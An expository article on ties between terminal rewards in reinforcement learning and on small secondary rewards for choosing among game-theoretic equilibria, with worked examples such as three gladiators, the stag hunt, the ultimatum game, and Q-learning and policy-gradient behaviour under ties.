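# Ties Between Terminal Rewards in Reinforcement Learning, and Secondary Rewards That Choose Among Equilibria

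## Terminal rewards, ties and equilibria

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In many tasks the agent gets a reward only at the end, called a *terminal reward*. A chess program, for example, may get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and nothing for individual moves. This reward matches the objective exactly, and designers don't have to estimate the value of pieces such as bishops.

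Sometimes two or more actions have the same expected reward, which gives the agent no reason to choose one over another. This is a *tie* between actions, which is different from a drawn game. A tie is harmless when the agent is alone, but when there are other players, the agent's choice between tied actions can decide whether one of them wins or loses. One remedy is a small *secondary reward*, which is meant to settle only the choices that the main objective, or *primary reward*, leaves open. Understanding when this works requires a few ideas from reinforcement learning and from game theory, the mathematics of decisions that affect one another.

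### States, actions and returns

A *state* is the situation an agent faces, and an *action* is something it can do there. McGill University's *Lecture 5* (2026) uses the example of chess, where the state is the board position and an action is a legal move. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may involve chance. Part of a chess policy could be "castle as soon as it is legal" or "open with the king's pawn half the time". An *episode* is one run from the start to a terminal state, after which nothing more happens.

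The *return* from step t onward is the sum of the rewards still to come, each shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

With a terminal reward, every term of the return except the last is zero. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent 15 steps away from it and 0.84 to an agent 17 steps away. At γ = 1, the return equals the final reward regardless of distance.

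The *action value*, or Q-value, is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. If a chess program wins 60% of its games after castling in a given position and loses the other 40%, castling there has a Q-value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Two actions are tied when their Q-values are equal, and the tie matters when no other action has a higher Q-value.

The same survey gives one of the simplest possible examples of a tie. Five cells stand in a column with an exit at each end, and only the bottom exit gives a reward, which is 1. An agent in the middle cell can go up or down. At γ = 1 both actions are worth 1, because an agent that steps up can still turn round and walk to the bottom. At γ = 0.9 the tie is broken, since going down is worth 0.9 and going up is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. Discounting breaks a tie only when the tied routes differ in length,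 and here the difference matters only to someone who cares about speed, since the agent reaches the same exit either way. Megiddo (2023) notes in *On "Indifference" and Backward Induction in Games with Perfect Information* that a lone player can settle a tie arbitrarily or at random.

### Games and equilibria

In game theory, a player's *strategy* is a complete plan that specifies what the player would do at every point where a choice might come up. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. When two cars approach each other on a narrow road, both keeping left is an equilibrium, because neither driver gains by swerving right. Both keeping right is another. These equilibria are *strict*, meaning that a driver who switched alone would lose. A Nash equilibrium can also include ties, where a player would neither gain nor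 lose by switching.

*Backward induction* is a way of solving games in which the players move in turn and see everything that has happened. It works out what players would do at the last decisions, then at the ones before those, and so on back to the start. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) applies it to a game in which two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 10 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. A player who has to move at 89 loses, because any move takes the total to between 90 and 99, and the opponent can then reach 100. The same reasoning makes 78 a losing position, then 67, and so on down to 1. The first player can therefore win by starting with 1.

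At 89, the player to move faces a ten-way tie, because all ten numbers lose. The opponent is indifferent too, since all ten let the opponent win. This holds generally for two-player games that one side wins and the other loses. *Tie-breaking in self interest cumulative subtraction games* (2025) notes that in the classical theory, if one player is indifferent, so is the other. With a third player, or with two players whose interests are not directly opposed, two endings can give one player the same reward and the others different rewards. *Completeness of Unbounded Best-First Game Algorithms* (2021) has to deal with this complication when it extends game-search methods beyond two players.

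Some Nash equilibria rest on threats that nobody would carry out. The same textbook describes a monopolist earning $5 million and a rival who could enter the market or earn $1 million elsewhere. If the rival enters, the monopolist can start a price war, which leaves both with nothing, or share the market, which gives each $2 million. "Stay out" together with "fight any entrant" is a Nash equilibrium, because the rival earns more elsewhere if the monopolist would fight, and the monopolist loses nothing by planning to fight if the rival stays out. But once the rival has entered, a monopolist who wants money will share. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* excludes such cases by requiring the strategies to be in equilibrium from every decision point onward, including points that play never reaches. Here that leaves only "enter" and "share", which is also what backward induction gives.

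When a player has several equally good choices, backward induction picks one of them and continues. A different pick can produce a different solution for the whole game.

### Three gladiators

Three gladiators have strengths 3, 4 and 5. When two of them fight, the weaker one dies and the stronger one loses strength equal to the weaker one's. The last one alive wins and gets a reward of +1, and the other two get −1. Suppose the gladiator of strength 3 must attack first. Each gladiator's starting strength serves as its name throughout.

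| Player 3 attacks | First fight | Second fight | Reward to 3 | Reward to 4 | Reward to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 4 | 3 dies, 4 drops to strength 1 | 5 beats 4 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Player 5 | 3 dies, 5 drops to strength 2 | 4 beats 5 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Player 3 loses either way. Attacking 4 makes 5 the winner, and attacking 5 makes 4 the winner. Both choices lead to subgame-perfect Nash equilibria, because player 3 gains nothing by switching and the other two have no choice to make. After the first fight, only two gladiators are left, and they must fight each other. Discounting does not break the tie, because both contests last exactly two fights.

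There are infinitely many equilibria between these two. If player 3 attacks player 5 with probability p, player 4 expects 2p − 1 and player 5 expects 1 − 2p. Player 3's choice of p therefore determines how players 4 and 5 fare, but player 3 is indifferent to p because it gets −1 whatever p is.

Edixhoven and Kosters (2018), in *Player preferences in N-player games*, call a player in this position a *kingmaker*, the usual term, and observe that a player who only wants to win has no basis for ranking the other two as winners. Kingmakers can arise without contrived rules, and Propp (1998), in *Three-player impartial games*, finds one in about the smallest possible game of Nim. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With three players and heaps of one and two counters, the first player cannot win. If that player clears either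 heap, the second player takes whatever remains and wins. If the first player takes one counter from the heap of two, two single counters remain, and the third player gets the last.

Rewarding second place as well as first breaks some ties but not all. Propp describes an approach by Bob Li that ranks all the players by how recently they moved when the game ends, so a player who cannot come first can still play for second. If gladiator 4 had to start, a prize for second place would break the tie, because gladiator 4 would survive the first fight and come second by attacking 3, but would die at once by attacking 5. Gladiator 3 would still have no reason to prefer either choice, because he dies first in both cases.

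If player 3 also receives a bonus of 0.01 when player 4 wins, attacking 4 still gives player 3 −1, but attacking 5 gives −1 + 0.01 = −0.99. Attacking 5 with probability p gives −1 + 0.01p, which is largest only at p = 1, so the bonus also eliminates the mixed equilibria. In the one remaining equilibrium, player 3 attacks 5, and 4 wins. Player 3 gives up no primary reward, while the result for each of the other two players can differ by 2 points, 200 times the bonus.

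Giving the 0.01 reward when player 5 wins would have selected the other equilibrium just as firmly. So somebody has to decide which winner to favour, and the usual criteria may not help. *An Efficient Optimal-Equilibrium Algorithm for Two-player Game Trees* (2012) lists some of them, such as the largest total payoff or the best result for whoever does worst. Its example game has one equilibrium with payoffs of 2 and 100 for the two players and another with payoffs of 1,000 and 4, and both criteria favour the second. Neither criterion helps choose between the gladiators, because the total and the worst result are both −1 whoever wins.

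The example also favors the bonus because only one player has a decision to make. An exercise in *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* shows that with several players, a tie-breaker can remove a game's only equilibrium in which nobody chooses at random. Alice, Bob and Charlie sit in separate rooms and each choose whether to press a key. Alice wins if an odd number of them press, Bob wins if exactly two do, and Charlie wins if nobody does. If each cares only about winning, just one of the eight combinations of choices is an equilibrium, the one where Bob alone presses and Alice wins. Bob has no reason to stop pressing, because Charlie would then win and Bob would still lose. The exercise then gives Bob a secondary preference for Charlie winning over Alice, and Charlie one for Bob winning over Alice. Bob now has a reason to stop, so this combination is no longer an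 equilibrium. None of the other seven becomes one, so any equilibrium must involve choosing at random.

### Exact ties, near ties and strict equilibria

When agents behave differently from one training run to the next, the cause is often something other than a tie between terminal rewards, though it may be mistaken for one. In those cases, a small bonus has a different effect than it would if there were a tie.

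The gladiators face an exact tie in primary reward, so any positive bonus settles it. Exact ties are common with terminal rewards because +1 and −1 give outcomes so few possible values. All moves tie in a position that is lost beyond rescue, but whether a position is beyond rescue depends on the opponents. All ten moves at 89 lose to an opponent who counts correctly, though one is probably slightly better than the rest if the opponent sometimes miscounts.

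That would make it a near tie, where the difference is small but real. Suppose that player 3, by attacking 4, has one chance in 500 of a lucky blow that wins the whole contest. Attacking 4 is then worth −0.996, while attacking 5 is still worth −1. Attacking 4 is now the right choice, and there is only one equilibrium. Yet a learner that has attacked 4 a hundred times has about an 82% chance of never having seen the lucky blow, in which case its records look just like those of an exact tie. If the designer now adds a bonus of 0.01 for a win by player 4, the value of attacking 5 rises to −0.99, and player 3 gives up its only chance of winning to collect the bonus. A bonus of 0.001 would not have changed the choice. The bonus should stay safely below the *primary gap*, the smallest positive difference in primary reward between the best option and any worse one, which is 0.004 here.

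A game can also have strict equilibria that differ in payoff. The standard example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 4. If both hunt hare, each gets 2. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 3. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, although both hunters would prefer the first. Neither hunter is indifferent in either equilibrium, because switching alone from stag to hare lowers that hunter's payoff by 1, and switching alone from hare to stag lowers it by 2.

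If each hunter receives a bonus of 0.01 for choosing the stag, a hunter whose partner is after hares still gets only 0.01 for choosing the stag and 2 for choosing hares, so the poor equilibrium survives. To remove it, the bonus would have to exceed 2, which is half of what the stag is worth and hard to call a secondary reward. If the bonus came only when both hunters chose the stag, no amount would be enough, because a hunter who switched alone would never receive it.

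The bonus does slightly change where learning ends up. *Learning to Coordinate*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, follows two learners who each choose between football and shopping and need to match. In all eight runs shown, they ended up choosing the same activity, and which one depended on their initial strategies. An outcome's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points from which learning ends at that outcome. In the stag hunt, the stag is the better choice for a hunter who thinks the partner will choose it with a probability above two thirds, or 66.7%. The bonus of 0.01 for choosing the stag lowers this threshold to 66.3%. Hares remain the better choice for learners that start well below it.

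## What game theory proves about indifferent players

A player's choice between tied actions can harm the other players, or harm the chooser because they react. In some games neither can happen.

A lone player is free to break ties at random as long as only expected reward matters. *Risk-taking and tie-breaking* (Doody, 2023) describes an exception in which a risk-averse bettor values each of two bets on a horse race at 2.125 but values a coin flip between them at only 2.03. Reinforcement learners normally maximise expected return, so the exception does not usually apply to them.

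### Two players with opposed interests

A game is *zero-sum* if the players' rewards always add up to zero, like the +1 and −1 of a win and a loss. Suppose a two-player zero-sum game has two equilibria, (a, b) and (a′, b′), with player 1's strategy written first. Let u be player 1's expected reward, so that player 2 gets −u and wants u to be small. Then

u(a, b) ≥ u(a′, b) ≥ u(a′, b′)

The first inequality holds because player 1 cannot gain by leaving a while player 2 plays b. The second holds because player 2 cannot gain by leaving b′ while player 1 plays a′. The same argument with the two equilibria swapped gives

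u(a′, b′) ≥ u(a, b′) ≥ u(a, b)

Together the two lines start and end with the same number, so all four quantities are equal. Every equilibrium therefore gives player 1 the same reward, called the *value* of the game.

The strategies are also interchangeable, meaning that (a, b′) is an equilibrium. Against b′, player 1 can get at most u(a′, b′), and playing a gives that amount. Against a, player 2 cannot push u below u(a, b), and playing b′ gives that value. Each player can therefore pick an equilibrium strategy without knowing which equilibrium the other has in mind.

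Apt and Simon (2022) also state the minimax theorem in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*. It says that in a game of this kind, every equilibrium strategy is a *security strategy*, one whose worst possible result is as good as any strategy can guarantee. The player therefore gets at least the value of the game, however well or badly the opponent plays. In chess, if three moves all keep a forced win, the player can choose any of them and still win by following up correctly, though the win may take longer.

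Ties need more care when the players move at the same time. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both show heads half the time, so heads and tails are tied for each player. A player who settles this tie by always showing heads still breaks even against an opponent who plays the equilibrium. But "always heads" isn't an equilibrium strategy, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, and an opponent who notices can win every round.

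### Where the guarantee fails

*Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales, 2018) uses the Battle of the Sexes to show that equilibrium strategies can fail together when the players' interests aren't directly opposed. A wife and husband each choose between the opera and a football match. If both go to the opera, she gets 3 and he gets 2. If both go to the football, she gets 2 and he gets 3. If they go to different places, both get 0. Going to the opera together is an equilibrium, and so is going to the football together. But if she plays her strategy from the first equilibrium and he plays his from the second, they go to different places and get 0.

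The couple's problem can also arise in a three-player game whose rewards add up to zero. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if a bystander who makes no choices receives minus the other two players' total reward. Here the bystander would get −5 when the couple meet and 0 when they don't, and the couple would face the same problem.

Neither player in the Battle of the Sexes is indifferent at either of these equilibria, so their only difficulty is coordinating. Ties add a difficulty that coordination cannot solve. Gladiators 4 and 5 have no decision to make, yet an indifferent third player's choice determines which of them lives.

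Without a guarantee, programmers also have to choose which equilibrium to play. Ganzfried and colleagues wanted a program for three-player Kuhn poker, a small poker game with four cards and one round of betting. Earlier researchers had found an infinite family of equilibria for this game. Ganzfried and colleagues picked the strategy with the best worst-case result against opponents who also play from that family. It won more than any of ten programs from a class project, although no theorem guaranteed that it would.

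Search programs run into ties more directly. The usual method for several players, Max^n, looks a fixed number of moves ahead, estimates what each position is worth to each player, and works backward by assuming that everyone picks the best option for themselves. If two options are equally good for the player choosing, this assumption doesn't determine the values for the other players. *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Multi-Player Perfect-Information Games* (2026) describes an alternative called Paranoid search, in which all the opponents form a coalition against the player whose turn it is. This makes the game a two-player zero-sum game and settles the opponents' ties, but it assumes that they would give up their own wins to harm that player.

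### When everyone shares the indifference

Marx and Swinkels (1997), in *Order independence for iterated weak dominance*, found a condition under which ties cause no such trouble. Its name is *transference of decisionmaker indifference*. Let r and t be any two strategies of player i, and let s be any choice of strategies by everyone else. The condition is that

if u_i(r, s) = u_i(t, s), then u_j(r, s) = u_j(t, s) for every player j

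In words, whenever a player's own choice makes no difference to that player, it makes no difference to anybody.

They were working on a puzzle about simplifying games by crossing out bad strategies. One strategy *weakly dominates* another if it does at least as well whatever the other players do, and better in at least one case. Crossing out dominated strategies one after another can give different answers depending on the order. In the table below, the row player's payoff comes first.

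| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Middle weakly dominates both Top and Bottom. Eliminating Top first makes Right weakly dominate Left, and the row player ends up with 2. Eliminating Bottom first makes Left weakly dominate Right, and the row player ends up with 1. The column player gets 1 in both cases. The order matters because, in the middle row, the column player is indifferent between Left and Right but the row player is not. Marx and Swinkels proved that under their condition the order does not matter, apart from duplicate strategies that give everyone the same payoffs.

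Apt and Simon show that in a finite game that meets the condition, each player gets the same payoff in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. This follows by backward induction. If the player making one of the last decisions is indifferent between two endings, so is everyone else, and each player's payoff is therefore the same whichever ending is chosen. The decision can be replaced with those payoffs, and the same reasoning applies to the decision before it, and so on back to the start.

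Two-player win-or-lose games meet the condition because one player's result determines the other's. Team games in which all the agents receive one shared reward also meet it. The gladiator game does not meet it. The Battle of the Sexes does, because a spouse who changes plans always changes their own payoff. The couple can still end up in different places, since the condition rules out only the problems caused by ties.

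The condition is also stricter than necessary. If a player has one winning move and two losing moves that favour different opponents, the two losing moves violate the condition, but no sensible player would choose either. Apt and Simon (2023), in *Iterated Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies in Well-Founded Games*, therefore work with the wider class of games that have a subgame-perfect equilibrium and in which all such equilibria of any given subgame give the same payoffs.

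Even in a two-player game, how one player breaks a tie can change both players' payoffs if their interests are not directly opposed. In the ultimatum game, a proposer demands a whole-number percentage of some good, and a responder accepts or rejects. Rejection leaves both with nothing. The responder does better by accepting any demand below 100, but gets nothing either way if the demand is exactly 100. The proposer therefore demands 100 if the responder would accept it, and 99 otherwise. These are the two subgame-perfect equilibria, and each player's share differs by one percentage point between them.

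One of the two equilibria disappears when the proposer can demand fractions. Apt and Simon consider a version in which the proposer may demand any share and the responder can reject only a demand for everything. If the responder would reject that demand, the proposer has no best move, because 99.9 beats 99, 99.99 beats 99.9, and so on. The only equilibrium is therefore the one in which the responder accepts. Economists often make a similar assumption, that an agent breaks ties in favor of whoever is paying. Here the assumption follows from requiring an equilibrium to exist, and that requirement is not evidence that a real or trained responder would accept.

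### Accidental ties and built-in ties

Many theorems about games assume that payoffs are *generic*, meaning that no player gets the same payoff from two different endings. The usual defence is that ties have probability zero if payoffs are drawn independently from a continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Whatever the first payoff is, the second has probability zero of matching it, and a finite game has only finitely many pairs of payoffs, so the probability of any match is also zero. Without ties, each decision has one best option, and backward induction gives one equilibrium.

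Rewards for winning and losing are different, because many endings share the same few values. Suppose a player in a three-player game chooses between two final moves, and each move makes one of the three players win at random. Both moves lose for the chooser with probability 4/9, and in half of those cases they make different opponents win. So the chooser is a kingmaker in two out of nine such decisions. With ten moves, the figure drops below 2%, because at least one move usually wins for the chooser.

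Megiddo objects to the generic assumption on similar grounds. An outcome includes what happens to every player, and a player can quite naturally have firm preferences about their own result and none about other people's. Theorems that derive backward induction from common knowledge of rationality depend on excluding this case.

The gladiators' bonus showed that a tiny change in payoffs can produce a large change in the answer, which is not the case in many areas of mathematics. So although changing every payoff by less than some tiny amount ε can always remove the ties, it does not solve the problem. Megiddo concludes that small perturbations do not give a reasonable way of making decisions, because other players have to anticipate the choice and their reactions may hurt or help the player who made it. More careful measurement would not help either. It may separate payoffs that are close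 because somebody estimated them roughly, but two losses are exactly equal.

### Threats that cost nothing

A player can have good reason to care how it breaks its own ties, because other players react to its choice. The two-player tree in *An Efficient Optimal-Equilibrium Algorithm for Two-player Game Trees* is an extreme example. Player 2 moves first and can either end the game with 4 for itself and 1,000 for player 1, or pass the decision to player 1. If player 2 passes, player 1 gets 2 either way but decides whether player 2 gets 100 or 3. Player 1 therefore gets 1,000 if player 2 expects it to choose 3, but only 2 if player 2 expects it to choose 100.

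If player 2 expects generosity, it passes to get 100, and player 1 ends up with 2. If it expects spite, passing would yield only 3, so it takes the 4 and player 1 gets 1,000. Player 1 therefore gains 998 from a reputation for spite and never has to act on it. The reputation also raises the combined total from 102 to 1,004. A program that breaks each tie as it reaches it, in favor of the larger total, would choose generosity and miss the larger total for the whole game. The algorithm in the paper therefore has to keep all the equilibria as it works up the tree and choose among them at the end.

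Most threats fail because carrying them out would hurt the player who made them, as with the monopolist's price war. A player who is indifferent between two moves loses nothing by choosing either, so he can credibly threaten to make one or promise to make the other. *Tie-Breaking in Games of Perfect Information* (Tranaes, 1998) uses this to define a stricter kind of equilibrium, which breaks ties according to their strategic effect, and proves that every finite game in which players see all earlier moves has at least one. This still leaves some ties undecided. For example, Gladiator 3 has nobody to threaten, because he moves first and dies in the first fight.

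A promise works best if it depends on what the other player did. In Megiddo's "Indifference" game, player 1 first decides whether player 2 gets 1 or 0, and player 2 then decides whether player 1 gets 1 or 0. If player 2 always gives 1 or always gives 0, player 1's choice doesn't affect player 1's own payoff, so player 1 has no reason to be generous. But if player 2 gives 1 only when player 1 has done so, player 1 can get 1 only by giving 1. The sensible choice is then to give 1, and both players get 1.

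A secondary reward that gives player 2 a small bonus whenever player 1 does well makes player 2 always give. Player 1 then faces a tie, and player 2's result depends on how player 1 breaks it. Getting the better result would require a bonus that depends on player 1's earlier move.

### Friendly and antagonistic players

Bhagat, Kulkarni, Larsson and Murali study simpler rules in *Tie-breaking in self interest cumulative subtraction games*. Alice and Bob take turns removing pebbles from a heap and keep what they remove. The numbers they may remove are fixed in advance, and play stops when the heap is too small for any of them. Each player wants as many pebbles as possible and does not care how many the other gets. A *friendly* player breaks ties in the other's favour, and an *antagonistic* player breaks them against the other. Both players commit to one rule for the whole game, whatever happens,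 which excludes the conditional promise in Megiddo's example.

For example, Alice starts with a heap of 14 pebbles, and each move removes 3 or 5. If she removes 5, Bob's best reply is to remove 5 of the remaining 9, and Alice takes 3 of the last 4. She has 8, Bob has 5, and one pebble is left over. If she removes 3 instead, Bob's best reply is to remove 3 of the remaining 11. Alice then removes 5, and Bob takes the last 3. She again has 8, but Bob has 6. Friendly play therefore gives (8, 6) and antagonistic play gives (8, 5), because Bob gets the pebble that would otherwise be left over.

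For games with exactly two allowed moves, Bhagat and colleagues prove that neither player ever does worse when both are friendly than when both are antagonistic. The key step is that a player who switches alone from friendly to antagonistic keeps the same total, while the other player's total stays the same or falls. If Alice switches first and Bob follows, her switch can lower only Bob's total and his can lower only hers. If the larger move is at least twice the smaller, it makes no difference whether the players are friendly or antagonistic.

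They conjecture that friendly play is at least as good for both players with larger sets of moves too. They tested 200 random sets of each size from three to ten, with no move above 25 and heaps of up to 300, and found no exception. That is decent evidence for small games, but the argument they used for two moves does not carry over, because with three moves a player can gain by turning antagonistic alone. With moves of 4, 5 and 9 and a heap of 61, Alice's three first moves lead to these totals when she is friendly:

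| Alice removes | Alice and Bob's totals if Bob is friendly | Alice and Bob's totals if Bob is antagonistic |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32, 29 | 32, 29 |
| 5 | 33, 28 | 32, 28 |
| 9 | 33, 28 | 32, 28 |

Against a friendly Bob, Alice prefers to remove 5 or 9, and Bob gets 28. An antagonistic Bob would leave her with one pebble fewer after either of those moves, so she now gets 32 whether she removes 4, 5 or 9. Because she is friendly, she breaks the tie by removing 4, and Bob gets 29. Bob gains from being antagonistic only because Alice is still friendly. If both are antagonistic, Alice gets 32 and Bob gets 27.

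Antagonism can also lower the antagonistic player's own score. With moves of 3, 8, 11 and 13 and a heap of 36, Alice gets 22 and Bob gets 14 if both are friendly. If Bob alone turns antagonistic, Alice's original first move would leave her with one pebble fewer, so she makes a different one and Bob gets 13. In both examples, Bob's tie-breaking rule changes his own score, even though he never gives up anything at the moment of choosing. To find out how a tie-breaking rule will affect an agent's own score, a designer has to work through the whole game.

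### Slips of the hand

Game theorists had an older way of choosing between equilibria, based on how stable each would remain if players occasionally made mistakes. Reinhard Selten proposed *trembling-hand perfect equilibrium* in 1975. In his model, every player has a small probability of playing each strategy they didn't intend. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if, for some pattern of mistakes, each player's strategy remains a best response as these probabilities shrink to zero. This removes many ties, because two strategies that do equally well against opponents who never make mistakes often do differently against opponents who sometimes do.

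It does not always break them in a direction the players would like. Consider this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Down | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |

Down and Right together form an equilibrium that gives each player 2, and neither would gain or lose by switching alone. But if the column player plays Left by mistake one time in a hundred, the row player gets an average of 1.99 from Up and 1.98 from Down, and so prefers Up. By symmetry, the column player prefers Left if the row player might make the same kind of mistake. The only trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is therefore Up and Left, which gives each player 1 instead of 2.

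In other games it rules out too little. In a variant of matching pennies, player 1 hides a coin heads up or tails up. Player 2 can win the coin by guessing correctly, but can also just grab it.

| | Guess heads | Guess tails | Grab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide heads | −1, 1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Hide tails | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |

Player 2 grabs the coin in every equilibrium, so player 1 loses 1 however the coin lies, and always hiding heads is as much an equilibrium strategy as any other. But if player 2 mistakenly guesses heads instead of grabbing, a player 1 who always hides heads still loses the coin, while one who hides heads half the time keeps it half the time. Always hiding heads secures the value of the game, as the minimax theorem guarantees, but gains player 1 nothing from this mistake.

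Trembling-hand perfection does not exclude it, because the definition allows any pattern of mistakes, including one in which player 2's mistakes are usually guesses of tails. Roger Myerson's *proper equilibrium* of 1978 adds that players make worse mistakes far less often than milder ones. If player 1 hid heads more than half the time, guessing tails would be the worse mistake for player 2, so nearly all of player 2's mistakes would be guesses of heads. Player 1 would then do better to hide tails. The same argument rules out hiding tails more than half the time, so only an even split is left.

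That answer depends on its assumption about mistakes. Against an opponent who habitually guesses tails, always hiding heads keeps the coin every time the opponent guesses, while the even split keeps it only half the time.

Both refinements vary what the other players do, so they cannot distinguish between two actions that give the chooser the same reward whatever the others do. After a demand for 100% in the ultimatum game, only the responder moves, and accepting and rejecting both give the responder nothing, so both equilibria survive. Gladiator 3 dies under every pattern of slips, so any probability of attacking gladiator 5 remains acceptable. The player needs some further preference about what happens to the others to settle ties like these.

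## What learning algorithms do when actions are tied

Gladiator 3 has no preference about who outlives him, but a program trained to play him will still attack someone. Its target depends on the learning rule, and often on details that the programmer chose without considering their effect on the other players.

### Q-learning

Q-learning estimates each action's Q-value from experience. In a game with a single decision, such as the gladiators', it updates the estimate for action a after each try:

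Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a))

Here r is the reward and α is the *learning rate*, which lies between 0 and 1. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally explores by taking a random one.

Both of player 3's actions always give −1, so what happens depends on the starting estimates. The table assumes a learning rate of 0.1, no exploration and a first attack on player 4.

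| Starting estimates | Estimate for attacking 4 after the first fight | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 | Attacking 5 now looks better, and the agent alternates between targets |
| −1 | −1 | The tie stays exact |
| −2 | −1.9 | Attacking 4 now looks better, and the agent keeps doing it |

In the first case, an agent prefers to attack 5 if it stops training after an odd number of fights, and its estimates for the two targets are equal if it stops after an even number. Programmers usually leave exact ties to a function that finds the largest entry in a list, and these functions commonly return the first of the tied entries. Swapping the order of the two targets in the code would then change who wins.

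When rewards are random, sampling noise determines which of the tied actions has the higher estimate. Suppose two actions each win half the time, so that both have a true Q-value of 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, each estimate keeps fluctuating around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.23. Which action ranks higher keeps changing for as long as learning continues, and the final policy chooses the one with the higher estimate at the end.

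A fixed order costs the agent itself nothing, as Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026) note in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*.

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2024), in *Value Function Interference and Greedy Action Selection in Value-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much the order of actions matters. Their agent received three scores instead of one reward, and the overall value of an outcome was twice the first score minus the product of the other two. One branch of the task led to a choice between (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1), both worth 9. The best outcome on the other branch was worth 7. In 100 trials for each combination of learning settings, the agent tended to learn the first of the two best outcomes when it broke ties in favour of the action listed first, and the second when it favoured the action listed last.

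Breaking ties at random did worse than always favouring the first action or always favouring the last. The agent kept running averages of the three scores. An even mixture of the two best outcomes averages (7, −3, −3), for which the formula gives only 5, so the agent often chose the branch worth 7 instead. It made this mistake in 1,493 fewer trials (almost 30% of all trials) when it favoured the first action, and in 1,385 fewer when it favoured the last. An agent with a single reward doesn't have this problem, because averaging two equal rewards gives the same reward.

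Learning can also make actions look tied when their rewards differ. Jehiel and Satpathy (2024), in *Coarse Q-learning in Decision-Making*, study an agent that sorts its options into classes and keeps one estimate per class. Suppose that half the time the agent has only an option of class X, which pays 1. The other half, it chooses between an option of class X that pays 0 and one of class Y that pays 0.6. If it always chose Y, its estimate for X would be 1 and X would look better, but if it always chose X, that estimate would fall to 0.5 and Y would look better. The two estimates are equal when the agent chooses X two thirds of the time that it has a choice, even though Y always pays more in that situation. Jehiel and Satpathy give conditions under which learning always settles at an indifferent mixture of this kind, and construct other cases in which the estimates cycle forever.

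### Policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The agent keeps a number θ(a) for each action, its *preference*, and converts preferences into probabilities with the *softmax* formula:

π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / Σ_b exp(θ(b))

Its expected reward is V = Σ_b π(b)Q(b). Raising θ(a) by a small amount raises π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and lowers every other π(b) at the rate π(a)π(b). Adding up the effects on V gives

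∂V/∂θ(a) = π(a)Q(a) − π(a) Σ_b π(b)Q(b) = π(a)(Q(a) − V)

Suppose three actions have probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and values (1, 1, 0). Then V is 0.9 and the gradient is (0.06, 0.03, −0.09). The first two actions are equally good, but the first has twice the gradient because the agent already takes it twice as often.

This lead keeps growing. Under the gradient, the two tied preferences rise in proportion to their probabilities, which keeps exp(−θ(2)) − exp(−θ(1)) constant. The preference for the second action can therefore never pass a fixed ceiling, while the preference for the first grows without limit. With exact gradients and a step size of 1, the probabilities develop roughly like this:

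| Updates | First action | Second action | Losing action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 60 | 79% | 20% | 1% |
| 560 | 91% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 59,000 | 99% | 1% | 0.001% |

The agent ends up taking the first action almost always, though the reward does not favour it. If the starting probabilities of the first two actions had been swapped, it would have ended up taking the second instead. Training runs that start from different random policies can therefore end with different actions.

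The lead grows only because the algorithm moves probability away from a worse action. Both of gladiator 3's actions are worth −1, so V is also −1 and the gradient is zero everywhere. With exact gradients, gladiator 3 would keep its starting probabilities forever.

In practice, an agent estimates the gradient from the actions it takes. After taking action a and receiving r, it changes each preference θ(b) by η(r − c)(1 − π(b)) if b = a, and by −η(r − c)π(b) otherwise. η is the step size, and c, the *baseline*, is a number subtracted from the reward to reduce noise. Suppose player 3 attacks each opponent half the time, with η = 0.1 and no baseline. If it attacks 4 and gets −1, its preference for attacking 4 falls by 0.05 and its preference for attacking 5 rises by 0.05, so the probability of attacking 4 drops from 50% to 47.5%. If it had attacked 5 and gotten −1, the probability of attacking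 4 would have risen to 52.5%.

These changes average out to zero, but they don't cancel in any single run. The policy drifts at random, and after 100 updates a typical run has moved to about 28% or 72%. The drift slows near 0% and 100% because the agent seldom tries the rarer action, so a policy that gets there tends to stay for a long time. Setting the baseline to the average reward of −1 would stop the drift, since r − c would always be zero. If the tied actions sometimes won and sometimes lost, the policy would still drift with an average-reward baseline, because the rewards would vary around their average.

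### Regularised learning

Many methods add a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy* ρ. The agent then maximises

Σ_a π(a)r(a) − τ Σ_a π(a) ln(π(a)/ρ(a))

The second sum measures how far π has moved from ρ, and the *temperature* τ sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one action to another cannot help, so r(a) − τ ln(π(a)/ρ(a)) must be the same for every action. Solving for π gives

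π(a) = ρ(a) exp(r(a)/τ) / Z

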